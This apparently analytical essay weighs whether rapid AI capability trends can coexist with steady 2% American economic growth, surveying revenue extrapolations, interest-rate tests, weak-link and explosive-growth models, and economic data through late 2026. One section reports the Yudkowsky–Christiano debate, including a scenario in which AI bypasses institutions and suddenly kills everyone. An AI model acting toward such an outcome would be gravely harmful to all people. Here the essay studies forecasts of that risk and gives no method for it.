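An exponential trend in technology does not have to change the rate of economic growth. Moore's law, the repeated doubling of transistor counts, held for decades. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) compares METR's chart with the record of American growth. It equates Moore's law to growth of about 40% a year and notes that income per person kept growing at about 2%. According to the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its user is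 not 100 million times as productive.

Jones also charts information technology's share of the American economy. It has stayed between roughly 3% and 4.5% since 1985, because the price of computing fell almost as fast as its use grew. A forecaster in 1985 could have correctly extended the transistor trend for decades and still been wrong to expect an economic upheaval.

In a 2001 essay, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued that accelerating technology would let the American economy grow faster than 3.5% a year, its supposed limit. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) compared this forecast with growth from 2002 to 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5% in only two of those years, 2004 and 2021, and 2021 was a rebound from the pandemic recession.

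Kurzweil's later defence was that GDP misses most of the value of digital goods because they are free. One estimate he cites put Facebook's American revenue in 2015 at about $8 billion, but valued the time people spent on the site at $230 billion, even at the minimum wage. If GDP misses AI's benefits in the same way, AI could transform daily life without breaking the growth trend, and the two lines would no longer conflict. But FAI points out that value missing from GDP can't be taxed or used to pay off public debt.

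Alternatively, computers may have raised growth that would otherwise have slowed. Jones suggests that electricity, engines and semiconductors may each have kept growth at 2% for a while longer, and that AI may be next. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of workers doing the same kinds of task, so automation already contributes to the 2%. On this view, one technology after another has sustained the growth line, as happened with the air speed record.

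Defenders of the AI forecast can answer that Moore's law is the wrong comparison because no computer of that period could do most paid work. However fast chips became, people still had to do the tasks that computers couldn't. The history of computing shows that a technology can improve a hundred million times over and still be unable to do most paid work, but it isn't evidence of what happens to growth if a technology can.

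So nearly everything depends on premise 2, the claim that some level of the AI trend amounts to doing most paid work. METR's chart doesn't mark such a level. Windows on Theory offers a rough way to find one, based on an assumption that it says is not really justified. Suppose that in some industry the share of tasks that take a person longer than T hours is proportional to 1/T. Each doubling of the time horizon then halves the share of tasks that AI can't do. At six months per doubling, AI would go from doing half of the industry's tasks to 31 out of 32 in two years.

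Automation has been much slower than this in the past. According to Windows on Theory, machines have taken over tasks steadily for 80 years, at single-digit percentages a year and often at a declining rate. If they took over 4% of the remaining tasks each year, going from half to 31 out of 32 would take 68 years. The faster projection also assumes that employers hand over each task as soon as AI can do it, and that how long a task takes a person is a good guide to whether AI can do it. That second assumption is true of METR's software tasks but not of most paid work. Someone can therefore accept the time-horizon trend in full and still reject extending it to the whole economy.

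If that step is right, the first signs in the statistics may be hard to recognise. FAI fitted a simple statistical model to American growth since late 2020 and used it to predict the range of quarterly growth rates for 2026 and 2027. An annual rate of 5% in one quarter would fall inside that range, so it would not be evidence of a new era, while 10% would fall well outside it. Elon Musk's prediction of double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, or by about the middle of 2027, will be easy to check.

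### How the choice of line decides the date

Forecasters can extend many economic trends, and these give very different dates. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) asks when AI will be able to do all remote work, and first estimates what that work is worth. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The worldwide figure is roughly $20 trillion, allowing for fewer such jobs in poorer countries. Erdil then asks when AI revenue would reach that figure, using the chipmaker NVIDIA's sales to measure revenue because they cover the whole industry.

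The table adds the same calculation for Anthropic's revenue. The other estimates date from April 2025.

| Line extended | When AI does all remote work |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, growing twelvefold a year | Late 2028 |
| Anthropic's revenue, growing 47% a quarter | Spring 2030 |
| NVIDIA's revenue, growing by a constant percentage | 2032 or 2033 |
| NVIDIA's revenue, with growth slowing by 30% at each doubling | Decades away |
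| Labour's share of American income | A century away or more |
| NVIDIA's revenue, growing by a constant number of dollars | Centuries away |
| Share of the economy that AI has automated | Centuries away |

The automation estimate comes from an interview with Patel, in which Erdil attributes this kind of extrapolation to the economist Robin Hanson and disagrees with it. Erdil thinks the constant-dollar line is much too pessimistic and the constant-percentage line too optimistic. He expects NVIDIA's growth to slow, and in 2025 he gave a median of about 20 years.

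His main precedent is the internet. The combined revenue of internet companies roughly doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. After the dotcom crash, the growth rate fell tenfold, and inflation-adjusted revenue has doubled at most twice since. A forecaster who extended the 1990s trend in 2000 would have correctly predicted that the internet would change the economy but vastly overestimated the revenue.

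The slowest lines in the table can be misleading because a share that starts near zero looks almost flat on an ordinary scale, whatever is driving it. If AI's share of the economy rises from 0.1% to 0.2% in a year, it would reach half the economy in about five centuries by adding a tenth of a point annually, or in eight years by continuing to double. Two data points aren't enough to show which path it is on. Labour's share has declined slowly since 2000, but mostly before modern AI existed, so extending that trend amounts to assuming that AI will make no difference.

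None of these lines, nor METR's, directly measures the ability to do remote work. The revenue lines come closest to measuring what employers will pay for, but the date still moves by centuries depending on whether revenue grows by a constant percentage or a constant number of dollars. A critic who appeals to "the economic trend" therefore has to say which line they mean, on which scale, and why they chose it, just as someone who appeals to the AI trend does.

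### Yudkowsky and Christiano on which lines stay smooth

In 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether economic growth would give any warning of advanced AI, which both consider extremely dangerous. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky had a similar debate in 2008 with Hanson, who expected an AI revolution as gradual as the agricultural and industrial ones.

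Christiano expects economic growth to speed up before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. He predicts that world output will double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, far above anything in the record. He reasons that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already have a large effect on the economy because developers are trying to make AI useful.

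In the transcript published by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky expects almost the reverse, that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He argues that world GDP is hard to shift from its trend because regulation and slow institutions hold back whatever technology makes possible. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would achieve little, because design is no longer the slow step. In his view, only an AI powerful enough to bypass those institutions could change the trend, and by then it would be too late to respond.

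Much of the disagreement is about whether a nearly complete technology has nearly all the effects of the complete one. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is the chimpanzee, which shares most of the human brain's design but has far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies are trying to make AI useful, so AI's usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky regards this as an argument from ignorance, because a difference between the two cases doesn't show that AI will follow a smooth curve.

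Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano treats steady growth as a reason for reassurance, which is why their dispute bears on the consistency argument. If Yudkowsky is right, we should see 2% growth until the end, so it is no evidence against the AI forecast. That also makes his view hard to test, because the statistics would look the same if AI never became dangerous. Christiano's view is easier to test. World output has been growing by about 3% a year, and for it to double in the four years to the end of 2030, growth would have to jump to 19% almost at once. So someone who expects overwhelmingly powerful AI before then has to side with Yudkowsky about GDP or expect an even sharper jump.

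### Growth over ten thousand years

The steady growth behind the 2% line is also recent. Tom Davidson notes in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, that growth in the leading economies has been constant for 150 years but that growth in world output accelerated greatly over the previous 10,000. For most of that time, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. In the late nineteenth century richer families began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer led to extra people, and growth stopped accelerating.

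If AI systems can do the work of researchers, extra output could again be used to add more researchers, and the old feedback might resume. On this account, the steady growth since 1870 depends on human labour being scarce, and under the AI forecast that scarcity ends. Extending the 2% line therefore assumes that labour will stay scarce, which is the point in dispute.

Cold Takes says the data fit continuous acceleration reasonably well, but are ambiguous. The main alternative is a series of separate growth modes, one before farming, one from about 10,000 years ago and one since the Industrial Revolution, each much faster than the last. In a 2000 paper that Cold Takes quotes, Hanson extended this pattern and found that the next mode might have a doubling time of two weeks or less. Even if the next mode were slower and output doubled every two years, it would double twenty times in forty years.

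This record weakens the claim that growth can't change, but it is a poor basis for a forecast. Estimates of output in ancient times are partly guesswork, and three growth modes give only two transitions from which to predict a third. Von Foerster's population curve projected continued acceleration after the feedback behind it had begun to fail. A forecaster who follows the earlier advice to date a trend from its last change would start the growth line in about 1870. That leaves a strong presumption in favour of steady growth, but the steadiness has a known cause that AI might remove.

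### The interest-rate test

Investors have money at stake on whether growth will change, so their behaviour may reveal what they expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed a test in January 2023, based on real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. They later developed it in an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. The test starts from a standard formula:

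r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is expected growth in consumption. ρ measures how much people discount the future, including the chance that they will be dead, and σ measures how strongly they prefer a steady standard of living. People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to die soon. In either case lenders become scarce and the interest rate rises, so the test covers both AI that brings abundance and AI that kills everyone.

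If σ is 1 and ρ is 1%, growth of 2% implies a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. Actual rates were far below 31%. The American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, and Britain had sold a 50-year bond with a real rate of −2.4% in late 2021. Real rates never exceeded 5% in the data Chow and colleagues collected, which go back to 1985 for Britain. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the markets were badly wrong.

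The jump to 31% assumes that investors are certain. Suppose instead that they see a probability p that, before a bond matures, AI kills everyone or makes them so rich that the repayment is worthless to them. If growth is otherwise normal, the formula implies that the yearly rate on a T-year bond rises by −ln(1 − p)/T.

| Chance of abundance or extinction before the bond matures | Added to the 10-year rate (percentage points) | Added to the 30-year rate (percentage points) |
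|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 16.1 | 5.4 |

The test is therefore much better at detecting confidence that AI will arrive within ten years than belief in a moderate chance of it within thirty. Without any AI, the basic formula predicts a rate of 3%, well above the actual rate in 2022. An error of that size could mask the effect of a 20% chance over thirty years, but hardly that of a 50% chance over ten. If investors shared the AI Futures forecast of a 35% to 65% chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028, and thought such AI would bring abundance or extinction within the decade, the ten-year rate would be at least four points higher.

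Real rates have risen since the test appeared. The American 30-year real rate was around 2.5% in 2025, about 0.9 points above its level at the end of 2022. If nothing else had changed, that rise would match a new 24% chance of abundance or extinction within thirty years. But inflation, government borrowing and central-bank policy changed too, and any of them could explain a rise that large. The ten-year real rate, at about 2%, was still too low to fit a large chance of either outcome within a decade.

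Several economists doubt that AI would push interest rates up. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", so a single growth rate in the formula may be too simple. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which people differ in what they own. Growth in the model rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), instead found substantially higher interest rates before AI labour arrives, on the assumption that households would then control it in proportion to their wealth.

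Chow and colleagues anticipated the objection that if only a small elite expects to become rich, everybody else will keep saving, which holds interest rates down. They answered that prices mostly reflect the wishes of the wealthiest people, and that growth of 30% a year would be impossible without benefits across the economy. Another objection is that nobody could profit from correcting the market. A bet on AI pays off only when the investor is dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter, so an investor who expects AI soon might spend more now instead.

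The most direct evidence goes against the simple formula, which predicts that long-term interest rates will rise when investors learn that growth or extinction is closer. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) tracked American government bonds around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

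Under the standard formula, the bond market's response to an average AI release implies that investors cut their expectations of growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.1 points. It would be odd for good news about AI to do either. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations. AI may shift income towards the wealthy, who save more of it, or improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. They say their data can't distinguish between these explanations. They also cite Wachter and Wachter, who infer expectations of high growth from technology companies' enormous spending on AI. Bond investors and technology companies may therefore have different expectations, or economists may be misreading one of the two groups. Low interest rates would be strong evidence against AI within ten years if the standard formula held,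 but the bond market's response to AI releases is a good reason to doubt that it does.

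## Asking whether AI progress and steady growth can both continue

The argument from older economic trends assumes that AI able to do most paid work would push growth far above 2% a year. Some economists who expect AI to become extremely capable doubt this, because they think the work AI can't do will limit the value of the work it can.

### Weak links

A hospital with instant and perfect diagnoses would still treat few extra patients without more nurses. Nursing is a weak link, a task that stays scarce and so limits total output however productive the other tasks become. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) used this idea in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* to build a model of AI in which growth depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

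How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. When σ is 0, inputs are needed in fixed proportions, so extra diagnoses are useless without extra nurses. When σ is 1 or above, enough diagnoses could make up for almost any shortage of nurses. Economists who study weak links put σ between 0 and 1.

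Suppose that output Y depends on two groups of tasks, A and B:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a · A^((σ−1)/σ) + b · B^((σ−1)/σ)

The constants a and b set the importance of each group. If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so when AI makes A unlimited, the first term shrinks to zero. That term was a share s of the total, where s is the share of GDP that people used to spend on those tasks. A share 1 − s remains, and solving for Y gives

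new output / old output = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, and making half the economy's tasks unlimited doubles output. If σ is 0.2, the exponent is −0.25, and the same change raises output by only 19%. The table gives the factor by which output rises.

| Share of GDP that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.606 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
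| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 100 |

The 19% figure also appears in Charles Jones's 2026 paper. According to the blog Conversable Economist, written by the managing editor of the journal that published the paper, Jones calculates that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs. This matches the formula with s at 0.5 and σ at 0.2.

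Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive labour is a third of GDP and that σ is 0.3, which also gives 19%, though they report 18%. An earlier draft of theirs has output 19% higher by 2060, but that figure comes from a simulation of gradual automation. These separate calculations agree by coincidence, so they don't confirm one another.

A 19% gain spread over ten years would add about 1.7 percentage points a year to growth, and over twenty years about 0.9. Growth would be a little under 4% in the first case and a little under 3% in the second, and would return to its old rate once the gain was complete. A doubling of output would add 7.2 points a year over ten years or 3.5 over twenty. So AI could take over all cognitive work within a decade and leave growth far below 30% a year. At the lower growth rates, several years might pass before anyone could be sure that growth had changed.

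The low figures assume that the output of the remaining tasks stays fixed, as if the people AI replaced stopped working. Suppose instead that AI took over half the economy and all the freed workers and equipment moved to the other half, where they were as productive as those already there. The output of the remaining tasks would double, and total output would rise 2.4-fold instead of 1.19-fold, even with σ at 0.2. Programmers can't quickly become electricians, so the true figure is probably between these two. But the weak-link result gives much less reason to expect steady growth over twenty years, when people have time to retrain, than over five.

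### How steady growth can hide a series of revolutions

Past inventions could have kept growth at 2%, as Jones suggests, without raising it. Suppose growth would be 0.5% a year without major new technologies, and each one adds 1.5 percentage points during the thirty years it takes to spread. If a new one arrives every thirty years, growth is 2% throughout. Someone looking only at the chart would see no sign of them and might conclude that technology has little effect on growth.

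Jones and Tonetti tested this idea against American data from 1950 to 2023. They estimated how much total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain, would have risen if businesses had never automated any task that people still did in 1950. In this scenario, machines still improve at the historical rate on the tasks they already performed, but 87% of productivity growth disappears. Most growth has come from automating more tasks, because improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon adds little when the weak links, the tasks not yet automated, limit output.

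The estimate relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks businesses had automated and when, a measurement Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". If businesses automated tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, machines' productivity grew at least 0.1 percentage points a year faster than workers', rather than at least 3.6. The explanation is plausible, but these data don't establish it firmly.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) points out that the number of researchers has grown exponentially for about 80 years while income per person has grown at a constant rate. Ideas seem to be getting harder to find, so the economy has needed ever more researchers to keep growing at the same rate. As population growth slows, the supply of new researchers will slow too, and growth may fall below 2% unless something replaces those researchers. So even if AI did a great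 deal of research, the growth rate could stay the same.

This weakens the consistency argument. A forecaster who sees 2% growth in 2035 could not infer that AI had stalled or that it had done little for the economy. But AI could still be a larger shock than earlier technologies. In the example above, a technology that added three times as much as earlier ones would lift growth to 5%.

### Models in which growth explodes

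Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year. At 30%, output doubles every two years and eight months. Davidson thinks growth could reach that pace if AI restarted the feedback described earlier between output and the number of researchers.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, state the condition for this precisely. They write output as

Y = A · K^β

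where K is everything that investment can increase, β is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1%, and A is productivity. They cite an estimate for the American economy that implies a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises productivity by 0.32%. Growth keeps accelerating if β + 0.32 is greater than 1.

At present, investment can buy machines and buildings but not workers, so β is about 0.4, capital's share of income. That makes the sum 0.72, which is too low for growth to accelerate. If AI systems can do any job, investment can buy labor too, which raises β to about 1 and the sum to 1.32. Doubling all inputs, including research, then eventually raises output 2.5-fold, more than enough to pay for the next doubling.

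Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument does not depend on new ideas. If a society invests 20% of its income, output can grow by more than 30% a year as long as building an AI worker as productive as an average American costs no more than about $15,000. They estimate the cost at roughly that amount, based on the price of computer hardware and a guess at how much computation a human brain performs. If the brain performs ten times as much computation as they assume, a society would have to invest its entire income to reach the same growth rate.

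Epoch AI's GATE model simulates how spending on chips leads to automation and growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% when the share reaches 50% to 70%. They set the elasticity of substitution at about 0.606, the figure in the last column of the table above. In a version where investors are cautious and workers don't move between tasks, growth is still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated.

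GATE's detailed predictions are not credible, as Potlogea and Ho say. In its standard run, world output grows by 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. The run also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Even in the third quarter of 2026, the five large technology companies discussed earlier had capital spending of less than $1 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may be spending too little, but also that the model may omit obstacles investors can see. It does not include the robots needed for physical work or the time firms take to adopt a technology.

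Jones and Tonetti's own model can explode too. In their slow simulation, automation continues much as it has since 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the fast one, machines of every kind improve as quickly as computers have. Growth is already 4.2% at the start, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks must always be done by people. (In a May 2026 talk, Jones showed a revised version in which growth reaches 13%.)

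The two sides therefore agree about the extreme cases. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if machines can do everything, but if people remain essential for even 3% of tasks, it eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) reaches a related result for wages. They may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if there is a limit to the complexity of what people can do and AI passes it.

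The slow forecasts depend on human work staying both essential and hard to replace for decades, while the explosive forecasts depend on AI and robots replacing nearly all of it. METR's trend line can't show which assumption is right, because it measures mostly software work, so even a time horizon of a year would not show that a machine could look after a patient.

Few forecasters are certain that growth will become explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not by 2100. They list regulation and shortages of land, energy and other inputs that investment can't quickly increase as serious obstacles. Davidson describes a survey in which every economist thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the survey included growth figures only from 1900 onwards and did not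 mention advanced AI.

### From longer tasks to faster growth

Boaz Barak, who writes the blog Windows on Theory, tries to connect METR's chart to growth directly. An earlier section described the first step, in which AI goes from half of an industry's tasks to 31 out of 32 in two years. To turn automation into productivity, Windows on Theory uses a simplified formula from the economist Benjamin Jones:

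productivity = 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ)

Here ρ is the share of tasks that people still do, and λ is how many times more productive AI is than a person at the rest. This is the weak-link formula with σ = 0.5, except that AI's output is large instead of unlimited. If people do half the tasks and AI is ten times as productive at the other half, productivity is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times its original level.

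The next table starts from that point, keeps λ at ten and applies the formula to a whole economy.

| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Tasks left to people after two years | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48% | 1.7% |
| 9% | 41% | 8% |
| 75% | 3% | 107% |

The bottom row is Barak's direct translation of METR's chart, with the time horizon doubling every six months. Barak considers it very aggressive and suggests that 9% may be more reasonable. The 2% in the top row is close to the historical pace of automation, according to the summary of Jones and Tonetti's data in Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). The economics is the same in every row, so whether growth stays ordinary or explodes depends only on how quickly longer time horizons turn into automated jobs.

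Barak also treats AI systems as additional workers. If output rises with the 0.6 power of the workforce, adding 10 million AI workers to 160 million Americans raises output by about 4%, and doubling the workforce raises it by about 50%. If AI supplied 100,000 new workers in one year and that number doubled each year, the added workers would be very hard to detect in the statistics for several years, but would outnumber the entire present workforce within about a decade.

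### How long adoption takes

All these calculations assume that employers use AI as soon as it can do a task, but employers rarely adopt a technology so quickly. Electrification took 40 years and computerisation 20, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Electrification was slow partly because factory owners at first used electricity to drive their existing machinery. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) explains that electric motors also let owners rearrange their factories, because machines no longer had to be connected by belts to a central engine. Much of the benefit came from the new layouts.

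AI may follow the same pattern. Baily and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey report in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. Productivity can appear to fall at this stage because firms pay to retrain staff and redesign their work before that spending produces anything they can sell. Economists call this dip, and the rise that follows it, the productivity J-curve.

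In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. On this view, the time-horizon line and the 2% line could both stay straight for years, because hospitals and courts change much more slowly than models do.

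Slow adoption delays AI's effect on output but doesn't necessarily make it smaller. It also helps the consistency argument less than it may seem to, because a critic who relies on slow adoption is no longer using steady growth as evidence against the AI trend.

Adoption may be faster this time, because a factory had to install motors, while an office can start using a new model the day it comes out. AI Frontiers adds that AI may speed up its own adoption by handling regulatory paperwork. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, which shows that some customers are moving quickly. However, that growth is weak evidence about the sectors where delay seems most likely. In May 2026, AI Frontiers cited Census Bureau data showing that fewer than 10% of firms in most sectors had adopted AI.

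### A disagreement about economics or about AI

Published forecasts of AI's contribution to economic growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30% a year, according to AI Frontiers. By 2035, the highest and lowest forecasts differ by nearly a quadrillion dollars.

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity by a total of 0.71% over ten years, while fellow economist Anton Korinek's scenarios reach growth of 18% in a single year. Measured per year, the gap is about 250-fold. AI Frontiers describes it as 25-fold because it compares Acemoglu's ten-year total with Korinek's annual figure.

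The economist Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) sets out the assumptions behind each forecast, which makes it easier to see where the forecasts differ. Goldman Sachs's 2023 forecast, for example, assumed that AI could complete tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point difficulty scale. It covered only 13 of 39 kinds of work activity and left out outdoor and physical jobs.

| Forecast | Effect of AI | What AI can do |
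|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Productivity 0.71% higher after ten years | Tasks worth about 5% of output |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points a year for ten years | Office tasks up to moderate difficulty |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow | Income 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Automation continues at about its past pace |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast | Growth near 10% a year in 2040 | All machines improve like computers |
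| Korinek and Suh, fastest | Growth of 18% a year | Every task that people can do |

The forecasts rise almost in step with the assumed ability of AI, so much of the disagreement is about capability. Bayesian Investor attributes nearly all of it to capability. Bayesian Investor accepts Jones's model but expects robots to match a typical person at general work around 2030, while the model's slow version implies the 2040s or later. The post forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, and Bayesian Investor expects Jones's equations to give about the same result with the post's assumptions.

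The weak-link formula shows why that goes a little too far. Suppose everyone agreed that AI would make half the economy's tasks unlimited. With Jones's σ of 0.2, output would rise by 19%. With the 0.606 used in GATE, it would rise by 190%. That tenfold difference comes entirely from the economic assumption. It matters most in the case closest to METR's trend line, in which AI masters computer work and people still do the physical work. As AI gets closer to doing every task, output becomes unlimited at any σ, so only capability matters.

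Critics also argue that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out important parts of the economy. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that, in the model, new ideas improve all tasks at once, although companies have the strongest reason to work on whatever is holding them back. For example, if nurses became the last scarce input in medicine, their wages would rise, and so would the reward for inventing a nursing robot. The model also has no AI workers whose numbers can grow separately from other machines, and it doesn't distinguish discoveries that improve AI from other discoveries.

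These objections are reasonable, but nobody has measured how much they would change the result. The article concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. Throughout the history of automation, many inventions have targeted expensive labour, and growth has stayed near 2%. The objection would matter only if AI made such inventions come much faster than before.

### The American economy in late 2026

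So far, aggregate growth looks ordinary. American output grew by about 2% in 2025. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025) puts growth in output per hour at 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6% since then, so even a return to the earlier rate would not be unusual.

Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, below its long-run average, though employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about one for every 800 American workers. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than its earlier trend would imply.

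Investment is the exception. In the third quarter, the five large technology companies' capital spending was about $125 billion higher than a year earlier, equal to roughly 1.5% of a quarter's American GDP. The direct contribution to growth is smaller, because some of the money goes abroad and imported chips don't count towards American output. More importantly, GDP counts a data centre when a company builds it, whether or not its AI ever makes anyone more productive, so a construction boom would raise growth even if Acemoglu were right.

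AI companies' spending does show what they expect. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a model that works backwards from this investment, assumes the companies are right about their prospects, and includes as many as two productivity booms around 2030. With both booms, average growth rises from 2% to 7%. In that model, the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point, far less than the simple formula in the previous section would predict, so low interest rates may be compatible with a boom of this size.

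The AI industry's output has grown much faster than GDP. Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* reports an estimate by economists that the American AI economy is growing by 2,000% a year, or 21-fold, but is largely invisible in GDP. Weak links would produce this pattern. When σ is 0.5, unlimited output from a sector that makes up 1% of GDP raises GDP by only about 1%. The explosive models would also produce this pattern early on, while the fastest-growing part of the economy is still tiny. Poor measurement could also contribute. International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) cites Coyle and Poquiz, who argue that national accounts may miss gains such as better quality and saved time.

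The economy is already well behind the fast simulation by Jones and Tonetti, in which income per person grows by more than 4% a year from the start and by more than 6% by 2030. For GATE's forecast of 23% growth in 2027 to come true, growth would have to jump almost immediately. Acemoglu's forecast, the slow simulation and Yudkowsky's prediction of ordinary growth until a sudden catastrophe all fit the data equally well. AI Frontiers judged in May that sceptics were "winning on points", partly because scientific productivity had not visibly risen. That reason is now weaker, at least in mathematics, where AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems.

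It will probably take many years of growth data to tell which of the remaining views is right. If annual growth typically differs from its average by about two points, an extra 1.5 points a year from AI would take about seven years to show up clearly in the data. An extra 0.7 points would take more than thirty years, and Acemoglu's 0.07 points would take more than three thousand. An extra ten points would be obvious within a year. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, a future with permanent weak links and one that ends in an explosion look the same for 75 years.

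More detailed figures could help sooner. AI Frontiers suggests watching whether wages fall in jobs such as copywriting but not in nursing or the trades, which would support Acemoglu's view. It also suggests watching whether AI spreads into heavily regulated industries, and whether scientific output starts to follow spending on computing instead of the number of scientists. Faster discovery would support the explosive models, because they depend on AI producing ideas.

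Robots may provide the clearest early test. Jones and Tonetti say people will probably still do some tasks for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of those tasks that growth requires. If robots are rewiring houses by then, the main reason to believe the slow simulation will be gone, even if GDP is still growing at 2%.
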